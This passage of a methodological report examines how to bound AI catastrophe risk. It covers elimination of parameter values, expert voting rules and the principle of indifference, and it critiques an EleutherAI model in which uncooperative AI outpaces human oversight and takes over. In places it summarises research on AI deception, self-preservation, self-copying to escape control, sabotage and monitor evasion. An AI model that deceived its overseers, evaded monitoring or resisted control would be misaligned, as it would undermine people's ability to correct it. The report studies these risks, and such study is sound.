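Statisticians have also used history matching with judgement alone to choose priors. Wang, Nott and colleagues (2016), in *Using history matching for prior choice*, address the problem that experts often cannot state a prior over a model's parameters, which may have no everyday meaning. Experts may find it easier to say whether a particular set of results would surprise them. The method discards priors that conflict with those judgements, so it rules out settings that define a prior, such as its width, rather than values of the model's parameters.

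In their main example, researchers give a toxin to 20 animals, five at each of four doses. The model's intercept and slope together determine how the chance of death rises with the dose, and the analyst must decide how widely the prior for each should spread. Hardly anyone has an opinion about the spread of an intercept, but two judgements about results are easy to make. It would be surprising if the chance of death were 1% or 99% at every dose, and unsurprising if it rose smoothly from 1% at the lowest dose to 25%, 75% and 99%.

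Wang and colleagues summarised each pattern by the total variance of the responses, which is 0.198 for the surprising pattern and 1.974 for the unsurprising one. For each candidate prior, they calculated the probability of a result at least as surprising as each of these values. A prior is acceptable if this probability is below an agreed cut-off for 0.198 and at or above it for 1.974. They started with 100 candidate priors, kept the ten best in each wave, and generated new candidates around those ten. After four waves they had found priors that met both conditions.

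A published default prior for this kind of model failed the test because its spread on the intercept was too wide. In this model, a very wide prior puts most of its weight on death rates near 0 or 100%, even though it may look cautious.

The toxin example shows that experts' criteria can include outcomes a model must leave room for, as well as outcomes it must avoid. A panel on AI might require a model to give a reasonable chance both to a decade with no serious incident and to a decade with several. This would rule out parameter values that make either outcome nearly impossible, and the experts would need less confidence to set this criterion than to name the right incident rate.

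Testing one output at a time can miss problems with combinations of outputs. In a second example, Wang and colleagues had 700 possible predictors of a quantity and only 125 observations. They wanted a prior that made a total variance of 16 plausible and allowed the predictors to explain either 5% or 95% of the variation. They expected a simple bell-shaped prior to fail, but it passed every test. When they checked the outputs together, they found that the prior made it implausible for the variance to be 16 and the predictors to explain 95% of it, although each was plausible separately. They suggest checking several outputs jointly once a candidate prior has passed the separate tests.

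### What stronger assumptions buy

Partial identification is a general theory in economics of what one can conclude from assumptions too weak to give a single answer. Charles Manski developed much of it. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he starts with what the data alone imply, usually a set of possible values, and then asks how far each added assumption shrinks that set.

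His simplest case is a survey that some people do not answer. Suppose 80% of people respond and 30% of them say yes, which is 24% of everyone surveyed. The other 20% might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share lies between 24% and 44%. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range, because its width comes entirely from the missing answers.

Assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents gives exactly 30%. Assuming only that between 10% and 50% of nonrespondents would have said yes gives 26% to 34%. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but give others less reason to believe the conclusion, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Nobody has a scale for measuring credibility, so the law is more of a reminder, but it is hard to dispute. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) presents the trade-off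 as a dilemma that better data can ease but not remove.

An implausibility criterion is an assumption in this sense. The parties can start with the criteria everyone accepts, report the risk range, then add a more contested criterion and report the range again. Readers can stop at the last criterion they accept. Manski describes the results of the weakest assumptions as a "domain of consensus" among researchers who disagree about the stronger ones.

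He also separates assumptions that data could contradict from assumptions that they could not. In the survey, no respondent's answer can refute a claim about the people who didn't respond. But the data can refute a claim about the whole population. If someone assumes that half of all people would say yes, the upper limit of 44% proves them wrong. In the incident model, data can refute a limit on L because people can count incidents. A limit on s is much harder to refute while no incident has ended in catastrophe, unless s is high enough that one should have done so by now. Unfortunately, limits on s would narrow the risk range most.

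Analysts may be tempted to estimate a different quantity when the range for the one they need is wide. Manski complains that economists often estimate a quantity nobody needs because they can estimate it credibly. An AI analyst could make the same mistake by reporting a precise incident rate instead of a wide range for the probability of catastrophe.

### Whose rejection counts

The phrase "the parties agree", as used so far, does not specify how many of them must agree. Suppose five experts each name the highest yearly number of incidents they would not call implausible, and their answers (also invented) are 3, 10, 10, 30 and 100. The cut-off for criterion A depends on how many of the experts must reject a value before it is ruled out.

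| Rule | A value goes if | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Single veto | Any expert rejects it | 3 |
| Majority | At least three of the five reject it | 10 |
| Trimmed | All but the most permissive expert reject it | 30 |
| Unanimity | All five reject it | 100 |

Under unanimity nothing goes, since 100 is already the top of the starting range.

The unanimity rule removes a combination of parameter values only when every expert rejects it. If each expert's criteria leave a region Rᵢ, the retained region is the union of all the Rᵢ, and the risk range runs from the lowest risk in any expert's region to the highest. Adding an expert can widen this range or leave it unchanged but can never narrow it, which is the reverse of what people expect from consulting more experts. A narrow range from three like-minded people is therefore worth much less than the same range from thirty people who disagree.

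The unanimity rule suits a public argument. Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject, and the rule keeps any combination that even one expert on the panel considers possible. But a single expert who rejects nothing, out of caution or to protect a position, leaves the full starting ranges in place.

Letting any one expert veto a value has the opposite defect. The retained region contains only the values that every expert accepts, so adding experts can only shrink it, and if they disagree enough, nothing is left. The result reflects the most dismissive expert on each point.

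Majority voting lies between these extremes, and a new expert can move its result either way. If a sixth person with a limit of 30 joined the five, a strict majority would need four rejections, and the cut-off would rise from 10 to 30. A seventh person with a limit of 3 would bring it back to 10. This is tolerable when experts differ by degrees, but works badly with two opposed camps, such as the eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together, because inviting one more person from either side could decide the outcome. A trimmed rule, which ignores a fixed number of the most permissive experts, protects against a lone holdout. However, the result is no longer a consensus because the rule overrules the experts it ignores, and the parties need to agree how many to ignore before they know who will be excluded.

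The parties must also decide whether the experts vote on each output or on whole combinations. Suppose a combination has three check outputs and each of three experts objects to a different one. The experts would all rule it out if they judged the combination as a whole. But if the panel agrees on criteria for each output separately, the combination survives under both majority and unanimity, because each output has only one objector. Voting by output is easier to organise and explain, but under unanimity it can keep combinations that nobody on the panel finds plausible, and the risk range may then be wider than the union of the experts' regions would justify.

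### Assuming the answer

Rejecting parameter values because they imply a high or negligible risk of catastrophe assumes the answer. For example, if someone adds a rule to the incident model that a ten-year risk above 10% is implausible, the risk range will end at 10%. That limit provides no new information about the risk, because it only restates the rule.

Modellers often do something like this informally. When a model's result looks absurd, they change the assumptions that led to it. This is a sensible way to learn how a model works, but it is not sensible to present the revised result as evidence for the belief that guided the changes.

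Part of the remedy is to apply criteria only to the outputs used as checks, never to the target. Edwards and colleagues rejected simulations in which the Atlantic circulation had collapsed by 2000, which we know did not happen, but they did not reject any for collapsing between then and 2100. If they had, the surviving simulations could not have provided evidence about a future collapse.

In a small model this safeguard is weaker than it looks. The ten-year risk and the chance of three quiet years both depend only on Ls, so any limit on one also limits the other. Criterion B is acceptable because three years passed without a catastrophe, which the rejected values made very unlikely. But suppose the parties had required the chance of three quiet years to be at least 97%. The record gives no support for this requirement, since values that imply a 90% chance fit the record almost as well. The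 requirement would still cap the ten-year risk at 9.7%, so it is circular even though it refers only to a check output. A useful test is whether the reason for each cut-off would persuade someone who expects a catastrophe.

The other part of the remedy is to fix the criteria before anyone runs the model. Otherwise people can try several cut-offs, pick the one that gives the risk range they prefer, and justify it afterwards. This model is so simple that anyone can work out the effect of a criterion without running it, so the analyst might collect judgements from experts who have not seen the formula. Sometimes the parties will learn from a run that they chose a criterion carelessly. They can then change it, provided they also report the risk range under the old version.

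A limit on the target has one legitimate use, which is to show someone who is already confident that the ten-year risk is below 1% what this commits them to. In the incident model, Ls must then be below about 0.001, so if there are ten incidents a year, fewer than one in 10,000 can end in catastrophe. This is a conclusion about the parameters, and it may well make the person less confident that the risk is below 1%.

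### Implausible or merely unproven

Members of a panel could agree that a value is "implausible" while meaning different things by the word. In an implausibility criterion, it means that the parties have a reason to reject the value, whereas in reviews of evidence it can describe the quality of the available studies and the direction of their results.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the word in this second way in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. Three reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences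 by majority vote. High-quality evidence received the label "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on its direction, and weaker evidence received "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Very poor evidence in either direction, or an unresolved conflict between studies, counted as "speculative".

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible, and Uuk and colleagues give loss of control as a whole the same rating. They state that the rating is not a probability and does not mean that the risk is unlikely. Most of the studies found signs of the properties, but in artificial settings that may not resemble real use.

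An analyst who read these labels as probabilities would discard the wrong values. For example, one parameter might be the chance that an advanced system can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. The review rates this ability as speculative because a study by Pan and colleagues found evidence for it and one by Black and colleagues found evidence against it. That gives the parties no reason to discard high or low values, so they should keep the whole starting range.

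The review gives only one property a negative label, rating situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) as weakly implausible. Even this rating would be a poor basis for elimination, because it changes to highly implausible under strict scoring and could become weakly plausible under generous scoring. The evidence also comes from models released up to mid-2025, whereas a catastrophe model requires a value for the systems that might cause a catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues add that convincing evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to obtain responsibly, since a realistic enough test could itself be dangerous. A rule that eliminates any ability nobody has demonstrated would therefore always eliminate those abilities.

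A lack of evidence can justify a criterion if people would have expected to see evidence by now. Under criterion A, for example, the parties reject rates above ten incidents a year because they think that so many would have come to light. But Uuk and colleagues caution that people may be unable to detect the most severe losses of control or trace them to their cause. If only one incident in five comes to light, ten known incidents a year correspond to fifty actual ones, and the parties should raise the cut-off for L from 10 to 50.

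## What the surviving region says about the risk

After the elimination, an analyst can report the range from the lowest to the highest risk in the surviving region, or the share of surviving points with a risk above, say, 10%. To get the share, the analyst draws many points from the region and counts those above the threshold. Unlike the range, the share depends on how the analyst spaced the points, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that the risk is high, though many readers will read it that way.

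*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) states the difference formally. Given a set of admissible possibilities, the best bounds on a quantity are its lowest and highest values over the set. Adding a prior over the set gives a single number instead, the quantity's average under that prior. A sampling scheme acts as a prior even if the analyst doesn't call it one.

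### The same region gives 27% or 98%

In the invented incident model, criteria A and B leave L (incidents a year) between 0.01 and 10, s (the fraction that are catastrophic) between 0.00001 and 1, and Ls no higher than 0.9986. The ten-year risk, 1 − exp(−10Ls), exceeds 10% when Ls is above −ln(0.9)/10, or about 0.01054, so the high-risk combinations that remain have Ls between 0.01054 and 0.9986. Their share of the retained region is their area divided by the region's total area.

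Suppose the analyst samples L and s evenly in logarithms, so that every factor of ten gets equal weight. The ranges of a = log₁₀ L, from −2 to 1, and b = log₁₀ s, from −5 to 0, form a rectangle with an area of 3 × 5 = 15. Because log₁₀(Ls) = a + b, a limit on Ls cuts a right-angled triangle off the corner where a = 1 and b = 0.

- Criterion B discards points with a + b above −0.0006. That triangle has two sides of 1.0006 and an area of 0.50, which leaves a retained area of 14.50.
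- The risk exceeds 10% where a + b is above −1.9773. That triangle has two sides of 2.9773 and an area of 4.43. Criterion B has already discarded 0.50 of it, so 3.93 remains.
- The share is 3.93 / 14.50, or 27%.

Now suppose the analyst samples evenly in natural units, so that values of L between 9 and 10 get as many draws as values between 1 and 2. For each L, the surviving values of s go up to 0.9986/L or 1, whichever is lower. The minimum of s is too small to matter here.

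- For L between 0.01 and 0.9986, every s survives, which gives an area of 0.989. For L between 0.9986 and 10, the area under the curve 0.9986/L is 0.9986 × ln(10/0.9986), or 2.301. The total is 3.29.
- The low-risk part lies under the curve 0.01054/L. Its area is 0.01054 × ln(10/0.01054), or 0.072, plus a sliver of 0.0005 where L is below 0.01054. The total is 0.073.
- The low-risk share is 0.073 / 3.29, or 2.2%, so about 98% of the points have a risk above 10%.

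The analyst could also space one parameter each way, which gives two more answers.

| Spacing of L | Spacing of s | Share with ten-year risk above 10% | Risk range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 27% | 0.0001% to 99.995% |
| Natural | Logarithmic | 44% | 0.0001% to 99.995% |
| Logarithmic | Natural | 81% | 0.0001% to 99.995% |
| Natural | Natural | 98% | 0.0001% to 99.995% |

The model, the criteria and the surviving combinations are the same in every row. Natural spacing puts nine-tenths of the draws for s above 0.1, while logarithmic spacing puts only one-fifth there. The 27% share under logarithmic spacing also depends heavily on the lower end of the starting range for s. Extending that range down to 10⁻⁸ would reduce the share to 17% without any new evidence about AI.

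The same problem occurs in other fields. *Constraints versus Priors*, a statistics paper, gives simple cases in which supposedly uninformative priors are extremely informative. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) criticises the common practice of running a model many times with random inputs and counting the bad outcomes. If the analyst treats ignorance as randomness, the count may significantly understate the risk.

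Another reason not to treat survivors as equals is that some may simply be bad candidates that the procedure missed. *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models with multiple intrinsic timescales* (2022) applied history matching to a toy model of the atmosphere and took five parameter sets that had not been ruled out. On closer inspection, one was clearly a bad candidate.

### The principle of indifference

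Both ways of counting rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Leibniz stated a version in 1678, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921. The principle sometimes works very well. For a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart, treating all positions and angles as equally likely gives a 1/π chance, about 32%, that the needle crosses a line. Experiments agree closely with this prediction.

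Indifference gives different probabilities depending on how people divide up the possibilities. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* use the example of an object of unknown colour. It is either red or not red, so indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, and the three probabilities add up to 3/2. Applying the principle only to the finest division of the possibilities would not solve this for a continuous parameter such as s, which has no finest division because any interval can be split further.

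The standard example for continuous quantities is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen asks for the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. Spreading probability evenly over edge lengths gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over face areas, which go up to 4 cm², gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, gives 1/8, even though the question is about the same cubes each time.

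The best known of several such paradoxes that Joseph Bertrand published in the late nineteenth century concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if its endpoints are uniform on the circle, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc. The 27% and 98% in the incident model also differ because a different quantity is assumed to be uniform in each case.

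### What the defences assume

Defenders of the principle reply that a problem often contains more information than people notice. Bertrand doesn't say how large the circle is or exactly where it lies, so the answer should not change if someone enlarges, rotates or shifts it. Only 1/2 meets that requirement. Jaynes (1973) argued on these grounds that Bertrand's problem has a unique solution. He also claimed that experiments would be far more likely to produce this distribution than any other, because it requires the least skill from the person throwing the chords.

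An analyst can sometimes use the same argument to decide how to space a parameter. Probability should be spread evenly over the parameter's natural units if the position of zero is arbitrary, and evenly over its logarithm if the parameter is always positive and only its unit is arbitrary. In the cube factory, logarithmic spacing gives the same 63.1% chance that an edge between 1 and 3 cm is at most 2 cm and that a face between 1 and 9 cm² is at most 4 cm². Van Fraassen accepts this as a real success, though it only works for ranges that exclude zero.

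Logarithmic spacing doesn't give a unique answer for proportions. If a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, the probability that at least half is water depends on which quantity is spaced logarithmically. Spacing the proportion of water this way from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 26.8%, while spacing the ratio of wine to water from 1/9 to 9 gives 50%. Both descriptions contain the same information, and the same argument supports both answers. According to van Fraassen, even Jaynes accepted that the ambiguity remains for this problem.

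In the incident model, the invariance argument is somewhat persuasive for L, since the result shouldn't depend on whether the parties count incidents per year or per month. But s is a proportion, like the water in the glass. The parties could equally describe it by the odds that an incident ends in catastrophe, and logarithmic spacing of the odds would give a different share. An invariance argument depends on an assumption about which changes leave the problem the same. Here that assumption is about AI incidents, and people who disagree about AI may well disagree about it.

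Under the more general principle of maximum entropy, the analyst chooses the most spread-out distribution consistent with what is known, with spread measured by entropy. If the analyst knows only a range, that distribution is uniform. But for a continuous parameter, measuring spread requires a baseline distribution, and without further information the method returns that baseline, so the analyst still has to choose between L and its logarithm. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that the method does no better than indifference on Bertrand's chords and creates a new paradox.

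*What You See Is What You Get* (2014) defends the method against the charges that it depends on the choice of language and inherits the paradoxes of indifference, but denies that it produces objective facts. Even on this defence, the method is a rule for reasoning from limited knowledge, and a panel could not use it to find out how often AI incidents turn catastrophic. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* considers the principle's validity undecided, because nobody has proved that a consistent mathematical version exists or that none can. While that question remains open, the principle is a weak basis for a number that opponents are supposed to accept.

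### Indifference in a layered model of AI risk

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive advanced AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. With alignment, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. With oversight, people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Destruction requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of their four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures.

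A 50% chance of success for each layer gives a risk of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets 66%, while an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues present the 50% case as the view of a "moderate optimist", and they argue from the difficulties facing each layer that the risk is at least 5%. Someone with no view about the layers could also reach 6.25% by treating success and failure as equally likely.

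Grossi (2025) notes in *What are the odds?* that some methods of oversight would themselves use aligned AI, so they cannot work if alignment has failed. If a person is indifferent between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, half of oversight's 50% chance of success disappears. Oversight then fails 75% of the time, and the probability of doom rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which works by banning the research, raises the probability to 10.4%.

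He then considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding one catch-all layer with a 50% chance of success halves the probability of doom from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.39%. So indifference gives anything from 0.39% to 10.4%, a factor of about 27, depending on how finely someone divides the possibilities.

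Grossi's observation about oversight concerns how the layers depend on each other, and it would matter under any method. The exact figures are much less persuasive. He acknowledges that his argument relies on the principle of indifference and that the principle is controversial.

Someone unsure of a layer's chance of success can give a range instead of choosing 50%. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who puts each layer's chance between 5% and 25%. The probability of destruction is then between 32% (0.75⁴) and 81% (0.95⁴). They give the lower end as roughly 24%, which appears to be a mistake. Widening the range for each layer to 10% to 90% gives a probability of destruction between 0.01% and 66%.

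Grossi doubts that we can give even a range, because nobody can say how many unknown survival stories there are. This is a fair objection to any claim that the range covers every possibility. The range covers only the layers in the model, and adding layers could lower either end.

### Finding the ends of the range

Taking the lowest and highest risks among the sampled surviving points usually gives a range that is too narrow. In the incident model, the lowest risk among 1,000 surviving points drawn evenly in natural units is typically about 0.34%, more than 3,000 times the true minimum of 0.0001%. With a million points, the lowest is still typically about 0.0014%.

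Random sampling is more likely to miss the highest-risk points when there are more parameters. With ten parameters, a random point has a one in ten billion chance of lying in the top tenth of every range, which may be where the risk is highest. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (2020) describes retained regions that are small and broken up, and most random draws also miss regions like these.

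It is better to search for each end of the risk range directly, by minimising and then maximising the risk over the retained region. *Representing Model Discrepancy in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (Li, Hegde and colleagues, 2019) describes a method of this kind, based on a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. Researchers have applied the method to combustion, atmospheric chemistry and other subjects.

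A search can go like this:

1. Check that at least one combination survives. Li and colleagues calculate how far all the limits could tighten together before nothing fits. If the answer is negative, the limits already conflict and there is no range to find.
2. Start from a surviving point and change the parameters in whatever direction raises the risk, without breaking a criterion, until no small change raises it further.
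3. Repeat from many other starting points, including the riskiest ones in the sample. A single search can stop at a minor peak or fail to cross a gap between two pieces of the region.
4. If the search used an emulator, run the real model at the best point and confirm that it passes the criteria.
5. Do the same for the lowest risk.

*Interval Estimation*, a page in the manual for Sandia National Laboratories' uncertainty software Dakota, describes a local search that follows gradients, as in step 2, and global methods that explore the whole space. Local searches are fast, but one that stops too early makes the range too narrow, as sampling does.

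In the incident model, the risk depends only on Ls, so it is highest at every point on the curve Ls = 0.9986 where L is no higher than 10. Different searches may therefore finish at very different parameter values, and the analyst should check that they give the same maximum risk, not the same parameters. Combining the highest surviving L with the highest surviving s would be a mistake. Each occurs in some surviving combination, but together they imply ten catastrophes a year, which criterion B rules out.

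Agreement between many searches is good evidence that they have found the maximum risk, but it isn't proof. Finding a surviving point with a 62% risk proves that the maximum is at least 62%, but finding more such points doesn't rule out a higher one. To do that, the analyst needs an upper bound. Li and colleagues approximate the model with polynomials and solve an easier version of the problem whose answer cannot be lower than the true maximum. If the search reaches 62% and the easier problem gives 65%, the true maximum is between the two. In two earlier applications, with 55 and 102 parameters, computing the bounds took at most a few minutes on a desktop computer. The guarantee applies to the polynomial approximation, so an error in the approximation can still make the bound wrong.

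*Approximate Interval Method for Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation using Polynomial Chaos* (2011) computes outside bounds on a polynomial by rewriting it in Bernstein form, as a weighted average of a few coefficients, so the polynomial can't exceed the largest coefficient. For example, x − x² on the interval from 0 to 1 has coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0, so its maximum is at most 0.5. Splitting the interval in half and repeating the calculation on each half lowers the bound to 0.25, which is the true maximum.

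Runs left over from a best-fit search give poor estimates of either end of the range. In a model of human papillomavirus, *Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* (2024) found that such runs were tightly clustered, often at one extreme of the region of acceptable matches.

### Reading a wide range

The surviving range in the incident model, 0.0001% to 99.995%, consists of the risk values that the parties have not agreed on a reason to exclude, given this model and these starting ranges. It does not mean that a 90% risk is as likely as a 1% risk, or that any expert believes either end of the range.

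The midpoint of a range, which people often take as a best guess, depends on the scale, just as the answer in the cube factory does. The midpoint for the ten-year risk is 50% on a linear scale and 0.1% on a logarithmic one. If the parties work instead with the yearly rate of catastrophes, Ls, which runs from 0.0000001 to 0.9986, the midpoint is about 0.5, which gives a ten-year risk of 99.3%. The criteria give no reason to prefer any of these three figures over the others.

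One strange combination can set an end of the range, even if almost all the others are far away. "Almost all" is a share, though, and shares depend on the spacing. If the parties find the combination strange, they can propose a criterion that excludes it. An analyst who still wants to report shares can give them under several spacings, as in the table above, so that readers see how much of the answer comes from the sampling.

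## How recent AI risk models treat parameters nobody can pin down

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a model of whether people will keep control of AI as AI does more of the work of building its successors. EleutherAI discards some parameter values because they fit present conditions poorly, then puts probability distributions over the rest and reports its results as shares of the surviving samples. The model therefore shows how much of a published result comes from eliminating values and how much from sampling the rest.

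The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Work in the cooperative pool tends to produce successors that support human oversight, while work in the uncooperative pool tends to produce ones that resist it. Human developers are a third group of fixed size, so they have less influence as AI labour grows. The model outputs the long-run share of AI labour that is uncooperative. EleutherAI counts a run as high-risk if this share ends above 10%, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary.

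This target output is a share of labour, not a probability of catastrophe. The main model has no randomness, so each combination of parameter values leads to only one future. Any probability in the results comes from how often the sampling picks each combination.

### Seven sampled parameters

EleutherAI samples seven parameters. Two of them are leakage, the rate at which ordinary development work accidentally produces uncooperative AI, and observability, the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that developers' checks cover.

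| Parameter | Sampled range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| AI leakage | 0.006 to 0.22 (82% of draws) or 0.22 to 0.95 (18%) | 0.062 |
| Human leakage | 0.045 to 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Reproduction rate of the uncooperative pool, relative to the cooperative one | 0.85 to 1.35 | 1 |
| Observability today | 30% to 90% | 50% |
| Observability in the long run | 5% to 95% | 50% |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 0.73 to 5.48 | 2 |
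| AI relative to humans at monitoring | 1/3 to 3 | 1 |

Values for the reproduction rate and today's observability are evenly spaced on their natural scales, values for long-run observability are evenly spaced in log-odds, and values for the other four varied parameters are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. All remaining parameters stay at their central values, including today's true uncooperative share, which is 5%.

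Some of these ranges leave out values that EleutherAI itself treats as possible and that no evidence has ruled out. EleutherAI says it has no strong reason to think the ratio of evasion to monitoring isn't 10, but the sampled range stops at 5.48. It also lists as a possibility a reproduction rate about 30% below par, which would make the central path marginally safe, but the sampled range stops at 15% below.

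### Two uses of elimination

EleutherAI uses current data to set leakage. OpenAI monitored real traffic and found that deception rates fell from about 4.8% to 1.6% across model generations. Google DeepMind found sabotage in about 2–3% of simulated tasks in its audits. EleutherAI takes an observed rate of 2.5% from these figures and divides it by an observability of 50%, which gives a true share of 5%.

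It then assumes that leakage and suppression roughly balance today, and that AI leaks at the same rate as human developers. These assumptions leave one equation with one unknown, which gives a leakage of 0.062. This calibrates leakage to a single value, whereas history matching would have kept every combination of leakage and observability that reproduces the data within the stated errors.

This result only partly constrains the sampled worlds. Human leakage stays close to 0.062, but AI leakage varies by a factor of about 158 because future AI-led development could be much more or much less reliable than today's.

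The other use of elimination is closer to the precalibration that Edwards and colleagues applied to a climate model. EleutherAI draws current and long-run observability independently, then rejects any draw in which observability is now changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. For example, suppose a draw puts observability at 30% today and 95% in the long run. With the other parameters at their central values, observability would initially rise by more than 30 points a year, so EleutherAI would reject the draw.

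In this report's terms, the yearly change in observability is a check output and the 10-point limit is an implausibility criterion. The limit is a judgement, because nobody has measured observability directly. EleutherAI doesn't call this history matching. Because it then counts the surviving draws, its method combines elimination with ordinary sampling from a prior.

### Which results need the sampling distributions

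With every parameter at its central value, the uncooperative share settles near 25%. It crosses the 10% threshold when AI labour is about ten times human labour, which EleutherAI converts to roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's plain-language companion to the model, puts the 25% figure at the top of its predictions.

This figure doesn't depend on the sampling distributions, so someone who rejects them can still accept it as the result of one set of values. It is a poor guide to the results of other sets. Halving AI leakage brings the share to about 10%, and EleutherAI notes that slightly pessimistic values lead to a complete takeover by the uncooperative pool.

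Among the sampled worlds, 35% stay below the 10% line. This is a share of surviving points, so it depends on how the analyst spaces them. For example, 18% of the draws have AI leakage above 0.22. Under EleutherAI's equations, the long-run share in these draws stays above 18% even if every other sampled parameter takes its most favourable value. All the worlds below the 10% line therefore come from the other 82% of draws, and counting only those draws would raise the result from 35% to about 43%.

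If EleutherAI had left out the high-leakage draws, the headline would have been about 43%. If it had given them half the weight, the headline would have been about 21%. Both figures assume that the rejection rule removes high-leakage draws about as often as others. EleutherAI included these draws to represent worlds where alignment is very hard without letting those worlds dominate. That is a sensible aim, but no observation shows that their weight should be 18%.

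EleutherAI also asks how much people could learn by waiting. Overall, 35% of worlds end well. If the observed rate of misbehaviour is at or below today's 2.5% when AI labour equals human labour, that share rises to 60%, and if the rate is higher, the share falls to 29%. The same check is more informative when AI labour is five times human labour, with shares of 79% and 22%.

For these figures to average to 35%, only about a fifth of the sampled worlds can give the reassuring reading at parity. The percentages are also harder to interpret than they look, because many worlds are above the 2.5% mark before anything has changed. Every sampled world starts with a true share of 5% and an observability between 30% and 90%, so its observed rate today is between 1.5% and 4.5%. The check therefore sorts worlds partly by how observable misbehaviour is now, not just by whether it is getting worse.

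Someone who rejects the distributions also has to reject the 60% and 29% figures, but can still accept a weaker finding. Some worlds with a reassuring reading end badly and some with a worrying reading end well, so a reading at parity rules out neither outcome.

Doubling the rejection limit to 20 points a year has little effect on the results, which suggests that they don't depend much on the exact limit. It could also mean that the criterion removes few of the parameter combinations that matter. Both good and bad outcomes survive the stricter limit, so both also survive the looser one, because relaxing a criterion can only add combinations.

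The shares are more sensitive to the model's structure. When EleutherAI let leakage and the reproduction rate vary over time, the 35% share fell to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and kind of variation.

Without any distributions, the equations give only a range of outcomes. Inside the sampled ranges, the long-run share runs from about 0.5% to 100%, and parameter combinations near both ends pass the 10-point limit. This is compatible with EleutherAI's view that both success and failure are plausible and that nobody should read the model as picking out a likely path. EleutherAI recommends broad sampling distributions to represent disagreement, but concedes that arguments built on them don't reliably persuade decision makers when there is no consensus.

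### Different parameters, same present

The range is this wide, even though the model is tied to current data, because the best-measured quantity, the observed rate, is the product of two unknowns, the true uncooperative share and observability. An observed rate of 2.5% could mean a true share of 5% if developers see 50% of it, 2.8% if they see 90%, or 8.3% if they see 30%.

EleutherAI gives a more extreme case, in which the true share is already near 40% and developers see only about 7% of it. That also produces an observed rate of about 2.5%, so the observed rate alone could not rule it out. This case falls outside the sampled range because EleutherAI set a minimum of 30% for today's observability, based on tests in artificial settings and figures from cybersecurity.

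The observed rate is uncertain. EleutherAI reads the main evidence as 1% to 5%, which covers every starting point in its sample. Including audits that deliberately try to provoke misbehaviour raises the top to 20%, and dividing this wider range by the possible values of observability gives a true share of about 1% to 67%. Fixing the starting share at 5% matters less over time, because paths that differ only in their starting share converge. But the starting share also affects how much leakage an analyst infers, and leakage matters a great deal.

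Present data also reveal little about AI leakage because humans still do most of the work. EleutherAI puts human development labour at five times AI labour today, and 95% of the AI labour is cooperative. In the model's units, total leakage is therefore:

5 × human leakage + 0.95 × AI leakage

If both rates are 0.062, AI accounts for 16% of the total. A slightly lower human rate can offset a much higher AI rate without changing today's figures. The three pairs below all lie within EleutherAI's sampled ranges. The last column comes from solving its equations for the long run, with the other parameters at their central values.

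| AI leakage | Human leakage | Total leakage today | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.37 | About 6% |
| 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.37 | About 25% |
| 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.37 | Nearly 100% |

All three pairs fit a true share of 5% and an observed rate of 2.5% today. In the long run, human labour contributes very little, so the outcome depends heavily on AI leakage, which current data barely constrain.

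EleutherAI's findings imply that even a clean record could not rule out bad outcomes, though future observations could rule out good ones. For every sampled path that ends well, there is one that ends badly whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. But by the time AI labour equals human labour, a third of the samples differ from every good path by more than one percentage point.

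Matching to within two percentage points is a loose standard when the rate itself is around 2.5%. It treats a path at 1.5% and one at 3.5% as nearly the same, though a good measurement might well tell them apart. The finding is therefore strong evidence that safety cannot be established from today's rough figures, but weaker evidence that no measurement could establish it.

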